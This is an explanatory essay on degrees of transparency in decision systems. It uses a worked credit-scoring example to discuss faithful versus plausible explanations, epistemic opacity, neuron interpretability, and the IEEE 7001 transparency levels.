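# Degrees of transparency in decision systems, and how to measure the quality of their explanations

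## The grounds of a decision and how they can be known

A decision system is a person, a program or a combination of the two that turns facts about a case into a decision. Examples include a loan officer reviewing a file, software that refuses a credit card application, and a judge who reads a computer's risk score before setting bail. People affected by a decision often want to know its grounds, meaning the factors that actually produced it and how they combined. Someone who is refused a loan may want to check the lender's data, contest the refusal or do better next time, and each of these requires some knowledge of the grounds.

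Transparency is the extent to which a given person can know the grounds of a system's decisions, and opacity is the lack of transparency. Both depend on the person and the time. The engineer who built a scoring program may know exactly why it refused an applicant, while the applicant and the clerk who reports the refusal have no idea. Five years later, the engineer may no longer know why.

### A refused loan

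Suppose a lender refuses an applicant and publishes everything about how it decided. It uses a model, which here means a rule that turns facts about an applicant into a number. Each item of input to the model is a feature, and this model has three: whether the applicant has a high debt ratio (large debts relative to income), whether there are recent late payments, and whether the credit history is short. The number that comes out is the score, an estimate of the risk that the applicant will default, that is, fail to repay. The model calculates it like this:

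- The score starts at 0.10.
- It goes up by 0.40 if the applicant has a high debt ratio or recent late payments. Having both adds no more than having one.
- It goes up by 0.10 if the credit history is short.
- It goes up by a further 0.20 if the history is short and at least one of the other two features holds.

The lender refuses anyone whose score is above a threshold of 0.60. This applicant has all three features, so the score is 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.80. With three yes-or-no features there are only eight possible kinds of applicant:

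| High debt ratio | Recent late payments | Short credit history | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | no | 0.10 | approve |
| yes | no | no | 0.50 | approve |
| no | yes | no | 0.50 | approve |
| yes | yes | no | 0.50 | approve |
| no | no | yes | 0.20 | approve |
| yes | no | yes | 0.80 | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | 0.80 | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.80 | refuse |

Nothing about this model is secret, and anyone can check the sum, but it is still unclear what the lender should say when the applicant asks for the reason.

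One way to look for the reason is to remove each feature in turn and see whether the decision changes. Without the late payments, the score is still 0.80, because the high debt ratio is enough to bring in both the 0.40 and the 0.20. Removing only the high debt ratio also leaves the score at 0.80. Without the short history, however, the score drops to 0.50 and the applicant gets the loan. By this test, the short history is the only reason for the refusal.

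But that is an odd thing to tell the applicant, because someone with a short history and nothing else against them scores 0.20 and easily gets the loan. The largest item in the sum is the 0.40 for debt or late payments, which the test has just excluded. The last 0.20 is added only when a short history occurs with one of the other problems, and the model gives no basis for deciding whether to attribute it to the history or to the other problem.

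When the table has eight rows, one could fairly reply that it is the answer and that the applicant is wrong to want anything shorter. With thirty yes-or-no features, the table would have more than a billion rows, too many for the applicant to read.

A real credit score, from Germany's dominant credit bureau, SCHUFA, is in one way simpler than this example. It now runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of a person's points on twelve criteria. For payment defaults, SCHUFA publishes a range from 100 points, for a person with a resolved default, to 264, for a person with none. Because the points add up to the score, there is no leftover 0.20 to dispute. SCHUFA describes the score as the first completely transparent one in the world.

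Consumers complained about the new SCHUFA score even though its rule is public. In *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) reviewed cases that reached its advice centres between March and May 2026. One person in Saxony could not tell which factors had lowered their rating or how to raise it again. Another, in Bavaria, put specific questions to the company and received only a general description of the procedure. These cases were selected and are striking, and vzbv warns that they do not show how common the problem is. Some of the complainants were also comparing their new score with the old one, and a list of points for the new score cannot explain that difference. Still, the cases suggest that publishing a rule is not enough to make a decision transparent. A consumer in Hesse had a different complaint and asked what their flat had to do with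 their finances. That person already knew the factor and wanted a justification for it, which knowing the grounds of a decision does not provide.

### Models people can read and models they cannot

*Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) uses "explanation" to mean information that helps people interpret how a model learned or what it predicted. A global explanation, like the table above, covers how the whole model works, while a local explanation, such as "your credit history is short and your debt ratio is high", covers one decision.

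Some models are simple enough to serve as their own explanation. The usual example is a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in a decision. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) point out in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* that a person can understand a small tree as a whole, which gives a global explanation of every prediction it makes. A large tree may be too much to understand at once, but if it is not too deep, a person can follow the path a particular case takes through it, which gives a local explanation.

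The lender's rule can be written as a small tree. The first test is whether the credit history is short. If it is not, the lender approves the applicant, since no such applicant scores above 0.50. If it is short, the second test is the debt ratio, and the lender refuses if it is high. If it is not high, the third test is late payments, and the lender refuses if there are any and otherwise approves. The applicant with all three features is refused at the second test, so the path is "short history, high debt ratio" and does not include late payments.

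If we swap the second and third questions, the new tree gives the same decision for all eight kinds of applicant, but the path for this applicant becomes "short history, late payments". Each path correctly describes how its program ran. So two lenders with identical lending policies could truthfully give the same person different reasons. The grounds of a decision depend on how the system reaches its answers as well as on which answers it gives.

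When nobody can read a model, a separate procedure can produce a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a decision the model has already made. Yang and colleagues give a global and a local example. The global example is mimic learning, in which engineers train a small, readable model to copy the outputs of a large one, and then read the small one. The local example is a heatmap, which marks the regions of a single image or text that counted most towards the output. Because the explanation is separate from the model, it can be wrong about the model.

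Explanations read directly from a model seem to need checking, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They hold that someone has to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". Their example is attention, a mechanism by which a language model draws more heavily on some words of its input than on others. Many researchers had read the attention weights as a direct record of what the model relied on, but several papers from 2019 cast doubt on that reading. Yang and colleagues more or less say that explanations read directly from a model need no checking. They treat them as fully faithful, and they list attention weights among the explanations that need no separate procedure. The need for a check is easy to overlook with a tree of three questions, because checking it takes only a minute.

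### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately represents what the model did. It is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often conflate the two. They describe a system in which a second program, trained on reasons that people wrote, gives a plain-language reason for each of the model's decisions. These reasons will sound like ones a person would give, but nothing in the system ensures that they match what the model did.

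They illustrate why this matters with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. The judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning and acts on it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, this may be the worst outcome available, worse than an obviously useless explanation, which the judge would at least ignore. The credit example has a milder version of this problem. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that it refused because of the late payments, a reason everyone understands. The applicant clears them up, applies again with a high debt ratio and a still-short history, and scores 0.80.

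Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot identify unfaithful explanations by judging which ones are good, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject testing whether explanations help people do better at a task. For example, a system might highlight the words its answer supposedly relied on, but pick random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their results would improve, even though the highlights are a completely false account of how the model got its answers.

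Plausibility, unlike faithfulness, also varies with the audience. Yang and colleagues, who call a closely related property "persuasibility", give the example of a self-driving car, where the engineers may want a detailed explanation and the driver a short one. They add that tailoring explanations to please users is an ethical problem, because the explanations may persuade people instead of informing them.

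The opposite failure is a perfectly faithful account that helps nobody. A complete printout of a large neural network would be one.

### Why trained networks are hard to read

A neural network consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by its own number, called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A training program sets the weights, rather than a person. It starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly, over a great many examples, until the network's outputs come close to the right answers.

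Such networks already decide on real credit applications. The American lender Affirm has started to use one at shop checkouts, as the trade outlet PYMNTS reported in *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026). The network uses the transformer design that also underlies language models, and it approves some people whom Affirm's older models would have declined, including people with no FICO score, the standard American credit rating.

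The weights of a network are its whole rule, just as the four lines above are the whole rule of the credit model. Someone who has them can work out any applicant's score exactly. But the credit model's rule is written in terms of debts and late payments, while the weights are only numbers that act on other numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the values that the company's own language model computes between input and output as long lists of numbers that nobody can easily decode. Elhage and colleagues, quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), compare understanding a network to trying to recover readable source code from a compiled program.

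The natural way to start is to find out what each neuron represents. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists three observations that discouraged researchers from doing this. First, a single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs. A famous neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Second, the way a network represents a concept seems to change from one layer to the next. Third, facts seem to be spread over many neurons. The leading explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated inputs was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts wherever they do not interfere. If so, the inputs a neuron fires on are a poor guide to what it represents.

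In the autumn of 2026 several researchers argued that this picture is too pessimistic. Cammarata (2026), in *Neurons Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one language model have one main job (counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately), and offers this as a working hypothesis. He and his colleagues then tested another model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they were studying at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given short written descriptions of neurons, a second model could also distinguish random text from passages that would make a neuron fire, with 95% accuracy. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them, and found two unrelated concepts at once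 in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One of their neurons fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John".

These results are good evidence that many of the parts are readable, but much weaker evidence about the whole. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each step to keep the rise in error within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increases, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026).

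Even a perfect dictionary of 286,000 neurons would give only half of the grounds of a decision, because it would leave out how the factors combined. The credit model's three features have plain English names, and all the trouble with it comes from the one "or" and one "and" that combine them. Some of the best-equipped teams have adopted less ambitious goals. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's group, which used to aim at a full understanding of network mechanisms, now concentrates on work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's group had made a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier.

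An engineer with a partial map of a network seems to know more about why it refused someone than an applicant with a form letter does, and less than anyone who can read the eight-row table. People disagree about whether such comparisons make sense. One view is that transparency is all or nothing, so a person with a partly wrong or incomplete account of the grounds of a decision does not know them. Another is that transparency comes in degrees, so a person can know the grounds more or less well and one system can be more transparent than another. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly want researchers to grade faithfulness instead of treating it as pass or fail. A third view is that there are several kinds of knowledge about a decision, such as being able to predict it and being able to say how to change it, and that no common scale ranks a system that offers more of one against a system that offers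 more of another.

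## All or nothing, or a matter of degree

Nearly complete knowledge of a system's grounds is sometimes of very little use, so the all-or-nothing view is more reasonable than it may look. Suppose a clerk at the lender knows the refusal threshold and three of the four lines of the credit rule, but not the last line, which adds 0.20. For the applicant with all three features, the clerk gets 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.60. The lender refuses only scores above 0.60, so the clerk expects an approval. The clerk makes the same mistake about every kind of applicant the lender refuses, and so cannot predict any refusals despite knowing three quarters of the rule.

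Mathematicians treat a proof as all or nothing. If one step in a hundred has a gap, the theorem is unproved. An applicant who wants to contest a loan refusal may also need the whole explanation, because the lender may have left out a factor it had no right to use.

### Knowing all the relevant elements

Most later writers start from the definitions in Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. Computer simulations are programs that calculate step by step how something like the climate would develop. Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of the process's epistemically relevant elements ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge). The process is essentially opaque to the agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

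Let R be the set of relevant elements and K the set of those that the agent knows at the time. The process is opaque to the agent whenever R contains something that K does not. It is essentially opaque if the agent could never reach a state of knowledge in which K equals R. The credit rule is opaque to the clerk only until somebody mentions the fourth line. Humphreys thinks most simulations are essentially opaque to people, because they run too many calculations too fast for any person or group to reproduce. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, reads "essential" modestly, to mean that these particular agents have no realistic way of getting past their limits, not that opacity is a fixed property of the process.

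The word "all" makes the definition strict, since one missing element is enough for opacity. But Humphreys adds in a footnote that readers who want definitions of "partially" and "fully" opaque can easily construct them.

A more awkward question is what counts as an element. Beisbart (2021) points out in *Opacity thought through* that one can describe a simulation as a single computation that solves some equations, a series of computations of positions and velocities, or a huge number of additions. If the elements are large, a scientist may well know them all, in which case the simulation is not opaque. If they are as small as single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. The credit rule has the same problem on a small scale, since its elements could be its four lines or its eight rows. This is only a moderate difficulty for the all-or-nothing view, because anyone who knows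 all four lines can work out all eight rows. It is a bigger difficulty for anyone who hopes to count how much of a process a person knows.

### Rudin's argument against explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, is similarly strict about post-hoc explanations, by which she means readable models that copy an unreadable one, as in mimic learning. If such an explanation were completely faithful to what the original model computes, it would be the same as that model, and nobody would need the original. So any explanation that differs from the model must misrepresent it for some inputs. Rudin argues that if an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a person who cannot tell whether theirs is one of them has no basis for trusting either the explanation or the model. For high-stakes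 decisions, she recommends using a readable model from the start.

The credit model comes close to her figure. "The lender refuses anyone with a short credit history" gives the right decision in seven of the eight rows, or 87.5%. It is wrong for people with a short history and nothing else against them, whom the lender approves at 0.20.

The argument has a gap, however, because an explanation can leave something out without getting anything wrong. "The lender refuses people who have a short history together with a high debt ratio or recent late payments" is correct in all eight rows, though it contains none of the scores. Rudin could answer that the lender should throw away the scores and use that sentence as its model. Often that would be good advice, but it would not suit a lender that also sets interest rates by the score. A true statement about one applicant, such as the path through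 a small decision tree, is also not a claim about anyone else. The argument works best against explanations that are meant to stand in for the whole model.

Rudin also shows that an explanation can match a model's predictions but misdescribe how the model computes them. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history, but not race. Because race correlates with both in her data, a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule based on race, even though the original doesn't use it. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

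*AI in the UK* (2018), a policy report by the British House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence, calls it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system can generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this requirement might delay some uses of deep neural networks, which have many layers.

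Six paragraphs earlier, the same report concedes that full technical transparency may be impossible for some systems already in use and would often not help anyway. The statistician David Spiegelhalter had told the committee that telling "everybody everything" could be actively unhelpful. The committee can therefore hardly have used "full" to mean knowledge of every element. A later briefing, *Interpretable machine learning* (2020), summarised the recommendation as asking only for "an explanation". British government departments have had a duty to disclose details of their algorithmic tools since February 2024, with exemptions for commercial sensitivity, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). A department can publish more or fewer of these details.

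### San Pedro's case for degrees

San Pedro (2020), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that Humphreys's own definitions allow for degrees of opacity. San Pedro makes the argument by varying one thing at a time.

Humphreys relativises opacity to a time because people learn. If someone knows a few elements of a process in March and most of them in June, San Pedro thinks the process is intuitively less opaque to that person in June. At any one time, a process also seems less opaque to a person who knows more of it than to one who knows less. San Pedro extends this point to essential opacity, since agents also differ in what they are capable of knowing. Even for the same person at the same time, one process may be harder to see into than another.

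An agent's nature also limits how far it can reduce the opacity of a process. A person can make a process less opaque to themselves by learning, but if it is essentially opaque to them, some opacity will always remain. A different kind of agent may be able to reduce the opacity further or eliminate it.

A defender of the all-or-nothing view does not have to accept that transparency comes in degrees. San Pedro's comparisons show that people can know more or less about a process. This makes transparency a matter of degree only if the word means how much someone knows, and the defender uses it to mean knowing everything. Similarly, one climber may be 100 metres below a summit and another 1,000 metres below it, but neither is at the top. San Pedro relies on an intuition to move from degrees of knowledge to degrees of transparency, so part of the dispute is about what the word means.

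San Pedro also gives an example of someone reducing opacity on purpose. A pendulum of length L swings according to this equation, where θ is its angle from the vertical and g is the acceleration due to gravity:

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

In San Pedro's account, solving the pendulum's equation of motion for swings of any size requires a numerical simulation, which is opaque in Humphreys's sense. For small swings, though, sin θ is almost equal to θ. A physicist who knows this can replace sin θ with θ and solve the equation on paper. For a pendulum released from an angle θ₀, the solution is θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t), and San Pedro considers its derivation fully transparent.

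San Pedro admits that the opacity may only have moved into the physicist's expertise, and that approximations introduce errors of their own. The error grows with the angle. At 5 degrees, θ is about 0.1% larger than sin θ, while at 60 degrees it is about 21% larger. So the example is weak evidence that the original process has become transparent, because the physicist has understood a simpler process that closely resembles the original for small swings. But the example does show how an account that is false in general can be very nearly true for a known range of cases.

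### Grading faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg agree with Rudin that an explanation simpler than the model will misrepresent it somewhere. Rudin concludes that people should stop relying on such explanations for important decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should grade how faithful a method is, and where, instead of asking only whether it is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg reached this view by looking at how researchers test faithfulness. Nobody has an independent record of a model's reasoning to compare an explanation with, so researchers test for properties that a faithful explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind these tests, none of which holds for the credit model.

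- **The model assumption.** Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method therefore fails if it explains two such models differently. But the two decision trees in the last section make identical decisions by different paths.
- **The prediction assumption.** On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Take the applicant with all three features and another who differs only in having a low debt ratio. Both score 0.80. The tree that asks about debt before late payments refuses one because of debt and the other because of late payments.
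- **The linearity assumption.** Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. This is what makes it reasonable to test an explanation by deleting the parts it marks as important. In the credit model, deleting either the high debt ratio or the late payments changes nothing, but deleting both takes the score from 0.80 to 0.20.

Jacovi and Goldberg collected these assumptions from other people's work and do not claim that they are true. They think the assumptions are nearly impossible to satisfy fully, which is one reason critics keep finding counterexamples. The other reason is that an explanation is an approximation and loses information. Here they appeal to the pigeonhole principle. If there are more pigeons than holes, some pigeons must share a hole. Similarly, a method that always names a single feature can produce only three explanations for the eight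 kinds of applicant, so some kinds must share one. If the model treats two of those kinds differently, the shared explanation is inexact for at least one of them. A critic who looks long enough will find such a case for any method simpler than the model, so we learn little about whether a method is useful by finding one.

They propose grading faithfulness in two ways. The first is by model and task. A method might be faithful enough when a model judges whether film reviews are favourable, but not when it answers questions. The second is by region of the input space, meaning groups of similar inputs or even single inputs. For example, the rule that a short history means refusal is 87.5% accurate overall, but perfectly accurate for applicants with a high debt ratio or recent late payments. Applicants in that group can rely on the rule, at least as a prediction, despite its lower overall accuracy.

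This partly answers Rudin's worry about not knowing which explanations are wrong. It is a complete answer only where somebody can draw the boundary of the reliable region, which was easy here because the table has eight rows. With a billion rows, a researcher has to estimate the region from a sample, and some doubt will remain about any particular applicant. Jacovi and Goldberg do not offer a formula for either kind of grading, but leave that to the field as an open challenge.

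Rudin's alternative needs the same scrutiny. Jacovi and Goldberg, replying to her argument, warned about "inherently interpretable" models and want explanations from such models to pass the same tests as any others. Rudin herself describes a spectrum of models. At one end, people understand how all the variables work together. At the other, the models have only light constraints, such as a requirement that the score rise when a certain feature rises. So even a leading critic of approximate explanations accepts that models can be more or less transparent.

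### Ranking people without measuring them

Even if transparency comes in degrees, it may not be measurable as a number. Kennedy and McNally (2005), in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, describe a scale as a set of degrees, an order on them, and a dimension such as height or cost. Linguists can model the degrees as numbers, classes of objects, or mental constructs.

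The safest way to rank two people's knowledge of a process is by inclusion. If A knows every relevant element that B knows and at least one more, the process is more transparent to A. This method doesn't require deciding which elements matter most, but it often gives no ranking, because each person may know a relevant element that the other doesn't.

Imagine that the clerk has two colleagues. A trainee knows only that the score starts at 0.10 and goes up by 0.40 for debt or late payments. An auditor knows those two lines and the last one, the extra 0.20 for a short history combined with another problem, but not the 0.10 for the short history alone. All three know the threshold, and each believes that the lines they know are the whole rule. This is how they would do on the eight kinds of applicant:

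| Person | Lines known (of 4) | Scores right (of 8) | Decisions right (of 8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trainee | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Clerk | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Auditor | 3 | 4 | 8 |

By inclusion, the rule is more transparent to the clerk and to the auditor than it is to the trainee. The clerk and the auditor can't be ranked by inclusion, because each knows a line that the other does not. They are equal if we count lines, the clerk is ahead if we count correct scores, and the auditor is far ahead if we count correct decisions. All three counts are accurate, and the choice between them depends on what the knowledge is for.

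A partial order leaves some pairs unranked. An ordinal scale, like the finishing places in a race, ranks every pair but doesn't show how far apart the two are. A numerical scale also makes the distances meaningful, so one could say that the step from trainee to clerk is as large as the step from clerk to expert. Most claims about transparency need only a partial order. For example, "The engineer knows more about this refusal than the applicant" is usually true because the engineer knows everything the applicant knows about it, and more. "This system is 80% transparent" needs a numerical scale, which requires dividing the process into elements and weighting them. Beisbart's objection applies fully here, because dividing the process differently changes the percentage.

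Inclusion also ranks a smaller share of pairs as systems grow. With four elements there are 16 possible states of knowledge, which form 120 pairs, and inclusion ranks 65 of them. With ten elements it ranks about 11% of the pairs, and with twenty less than 1%. These percentages exaggerate the problem because they treat every combination of elements as equally likely. When two staff members learn a rule from the same manual in the same order, one will usually know everything the other knows. But inclusion usually can't rank two experts who have studied different parts of a large neural network.

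### What the word "transparent" requires

Kennedy and McNally's work also suggests a way to reconcile the two views. Some adjectives allow comparison but still have a strict standard. One road can be flatter than another, but strictly speaking a flat road has no bumps. "Flat" and "full" apply only at the top of their scales, while "tall" applies above some level that depends on the context. If "transparent" is like "flat", the all-or-nothing view is right that only a completely transparent system counts as transparent, but one system can still be more transparent than another, as the degree view holds.

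Kennedy and McNally offer tests for whether a word describes a matter of degree. "More transparent" sounds natural, unlike "more extinct", so "transparent" allows comparison. "Completely transparent" and "completely opaque" also sound natural, which suggests a closed scale, one with a top and a bottom. But a closed scale doesn't show that something must reach the top for the word to apply. Kennedy and McNally treat "visible" as having a closed scale, yet a spot is visible if anyone can see any of it, however faintly.

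Two further tests help identify the standard for calling something transparent, but they point to different answers. The first uses partial cases: a half-full glass is not full, while a half-open door is open. A partly transparent procedure seems more like the glass, since most people would hesitate to call it transparent without qualification. This suggests that the standard is the top of the scale. The second test uses comparisons. If the floor is drier than the worktop, then the worktop is not dry. But if a decision tree of three questions is more transparent than a tree of five, it is still natural to call both transparent, which makes "transparent" look more like "tall".

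So the tests conflict. One explanation is that calling both trees transparent is loose talk, like calling a theatre empty when there are a few people in it. Kennedy and McNally suggest treating such remarks as strictly false but close enough to the truth for the occasion. But then hardly any complicated system is strictly transparent, just as hardly any road is strictly flat. The other explanation is that "transparent" has both a strict and a relative use, and Kennedy and McNally do allow one adjective to have several interpretations.

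Humphreys calls a process opaque to someone if even one element of it is unknown to them. Everyday usage allows for a middle ground, such as a frosted window, which is neither transparent nor opaque. Beisbart also notes that Humphreys departs from ordinary language, in which opacity has to do with difficulty. Beisbart proposes calling a method opaque to the degree that it is difficult for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

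All of this supports treating transparency as a matter of degree when comparing systems. When people call a system "transparent" without comparing it to another, their usage gives the all-or-nothing view some support but does not settle the question. A regulator also cannot determine from usage how much an applicant ought to know.

### Putting a threshold on a scale

Practical decisions often need a yes or a no, and a threshold can supply one while transparency remains a matter of degree. The lender treats risk this way when it refuses anyone above 0.60. Jacovi and Goldberg want a similar way to say that an explanation method is faithful enough to be useful in practice. The Lords committee's "full and satisfactory explanation" also makes more sense as a threshold below complete knowledge, given what the committee conceded about technical transparency.

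A threshold does not need a number, because a regulator could instead require that people know certain elements or can do certain things with what they know. If they must predict every decision correctly, the auditor passes and the clerk fails, even though we cannot rank the two by inclusion. If they must get at least five of the eight scores right, the results are reversed.

A threshold below complete knowledge loses the guarantee that makes the strict view attractive, which is that someone who knows all the relevant elements can be sure no further element will overturn their account. The clerk would pass a test that required knowing three quarters of the rule, and would still be wrong about every refusal. A sensible requirement therefore has to specify which errors are acceptable, as well as how many.

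Someone also has to choose the threshold, and there may be no natural place to put it. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, calls a network "inference-opaque" when experts cannot, on inspection, say why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input. This is a yes-or-no definition. Søgaard then tests which properties produce this opacity by adding them one at a time to a model that people can read, and finds that size alone is enough. Most readers could not follow a decision tree with thousands or millions of nested questions, but there is probably no single question that turns a readable tree into an opaque one. A rule that allowed trees of up to fifty questions would still be useful and easy to enforce, even though a tree of fifty-one is hardly any harder to follow.

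## Several kinds of transparency instead of one scale

How transparent a system is may depend on what a person needs to know about it. The applicant whom the lender refused at 0.80 wants a loan next year, and only needs to know that the lender would approve the same person with a longer credit history. An official who checks whether the lender treats people consistently can do little with that information, and needs the rule for all eight kinds of applicant. A manager who suspects a typing error needs to see the form, even if they know the rule by heart. Any of the three could have all the information they need while lacking almost everything the other two need.

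Putting this on one scale would require weighting each piece of knowledge, and as with the clerk and the auditor, it is hard to see what could determine the weights except a purpose. On this view, we can't say how transparent something is until we specify who wants to know what, and for what purpose. San Pedro's comparison of the same person in March and in June is still valid, because the purpose stays fixed.

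### The rule, the code and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm by which a program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the input data and the machine that processed it.

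The lender has published its rule, so anyone can have functional transparency. But the lender's software could run either of the two decision trees that give the same decisions, and nobody can tell which from the published rule. Nor could anyone learn from the rule or the code that a clerk once mistakenly ticked "short history" for a man with high debts and twenty years of credit, who then scored 0.80 instead of 0.50.

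Scientists have encountered both gaps. Members of the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, calculated the same model with two standard software packages and discovered coding errors that nobody in the field knew about, although everyone knew which calculation the packages were supposed to perform. Balloon-borne telescopes have a problem with the run, because cosmic rays can flip bits in their electronics and corrupt the data. The code is fine, so locating the error requires knowledge of the hardware and the stored data.

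Neural networks show the opposite gap. Someone with the weights of a small network can trace an image through every neuron, and so know how the code produces its answer, yet be unable to say what rule the network has learned. Creel uses such cases to argue against Humphreys, who expected that breaking a process into acceptable steps would also reveal the overall rule.

Creel gives the example of a network that recognises objects in photographs. Google researchers made it generate pictures of the features it used to recognise a dumbbell, and the pictures included arms. The researchers guessed that the training photographs had never shown a dumbbell without somebody lifting it. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency because it exposed a fact about the training data. It did not show which neurons to repair. Similarly, if police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct,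 a score that uses past arrests to predict reoffending will reflect the difference, but neither the algorithm nor the code will show it.

Explanations don't always fit neatly into one of the three kinds. Creel treats a post-hoc explanation of a medical diagnosis, such as "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, therefore flu", as a form of functional transparency, while conceding that the diagnostic system never uses such a list to reach a diagnosis. The list provides knowledge of the system's rule only if it is faithful for patients like the one diagnosed.

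Greif divides transparency by level of description. A model has a level of computation and a level at which its parts represent things in the world, and someone may understand one without the other. In a hydraulic model from around 1950, valves and tubes represented parts of a national economy, so people could see the parts that mattered for the economics. Greif argues that opaque computation is a problem only to the extent that it affects the elements that matter for the inquiry. On this view, a model's transparency depends mainly on what people are using it for.

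If there are several kinds of transparency, "opacity" may not name a single problem either. Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, collected scientists' complaints, such as that they struggle to predict what their models will do, and looked for the underlying causes. Opacity as Humphreys defines it is one cause, but there are others, including a lack of informative higher-level descriptions of the models. Beisbart leaves open whether "opacity" should cover all these difficulties or only the one problem that does most to explain them. The narrower use might allow a single scale, which would measure that main cause. Since several partial causes have already been identified, the broader use seems safer for now.

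### What an owner releases and what a reader grasps

Creel deliberately sets aside secrecy and readers without technical training, the two issues that matter most to a refused applicant. Disclosure is what the owner of a system releases, while intelligibility is what a particular reader can understand. A lender that keeps a three-question decision tree secret has an intelligible system but discloses nothing. A company that publishes the weights of a large neural network discloses the whole rule, but hardly anybody can understand it. The puzzled SCHUFA customer in Saxony likewise had disclosure without intelligibility.

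A legislature can make a lender publish its rule, but applicants may still not understand it. Disclosure also has risks. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, point out that secrecy is often a system's first defence against attackers, and that a talking toy that explains its behaviour might reveal private facts about the child who owns it.

### A standard with five audiences

Winfield and colleagues described a draft technical standard on transparency. IEEE (2022), an international engineering association, published the final version as IEEE 7001-2021. The draft covers robots and software such as loan recommendation systems. It defines transparency as the transfer of honest information that is relevant to the causes of a decision, in a form meaningful to the recipient. This definition requires both disclosure and intelligibility.

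The standard has no overall score. It has separate scales, from 0 to 5, for five groups:

- users
- the general public and bystanders
- agencies that certify safety
- accident investigators
- lawyers and expert witnesses

The final version keeps five levels for each group, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. For robots, the draft's levels for users and investigators are roughly these:

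| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | The same log in a standard format, with high-level decisions |
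| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if ...?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

An investigator's level includes all the levels below it, while a user's does not. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so Winfield and colleagues warn that calling a system "compliant" without listing its levels would be misleading. In their example, an imaginary hospital cleaning robot needs only levels 1 and 2 for users but level 4 for lawyers, who may want complete records of how the manufacturer managed quality and ethical risks.

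The credit model can be rated in the same way if the levels for robots are adapted. If the applicant counts as the user, the published rule and its eight-row table serve as a manual, which is level 1. The lender could add levels 2 and 4 in an afternoon by building a web page with three tick boxes and a score. Level 3 is harder because it requires an answer to "why", and the lender still does not know what to tell an applicant who asks. With this model, "what if" is easier to answer than "why", although the standard ranks it higher. For investigators the model rates 0, since the lender has not said that it keeps any record of what its clerks type in.

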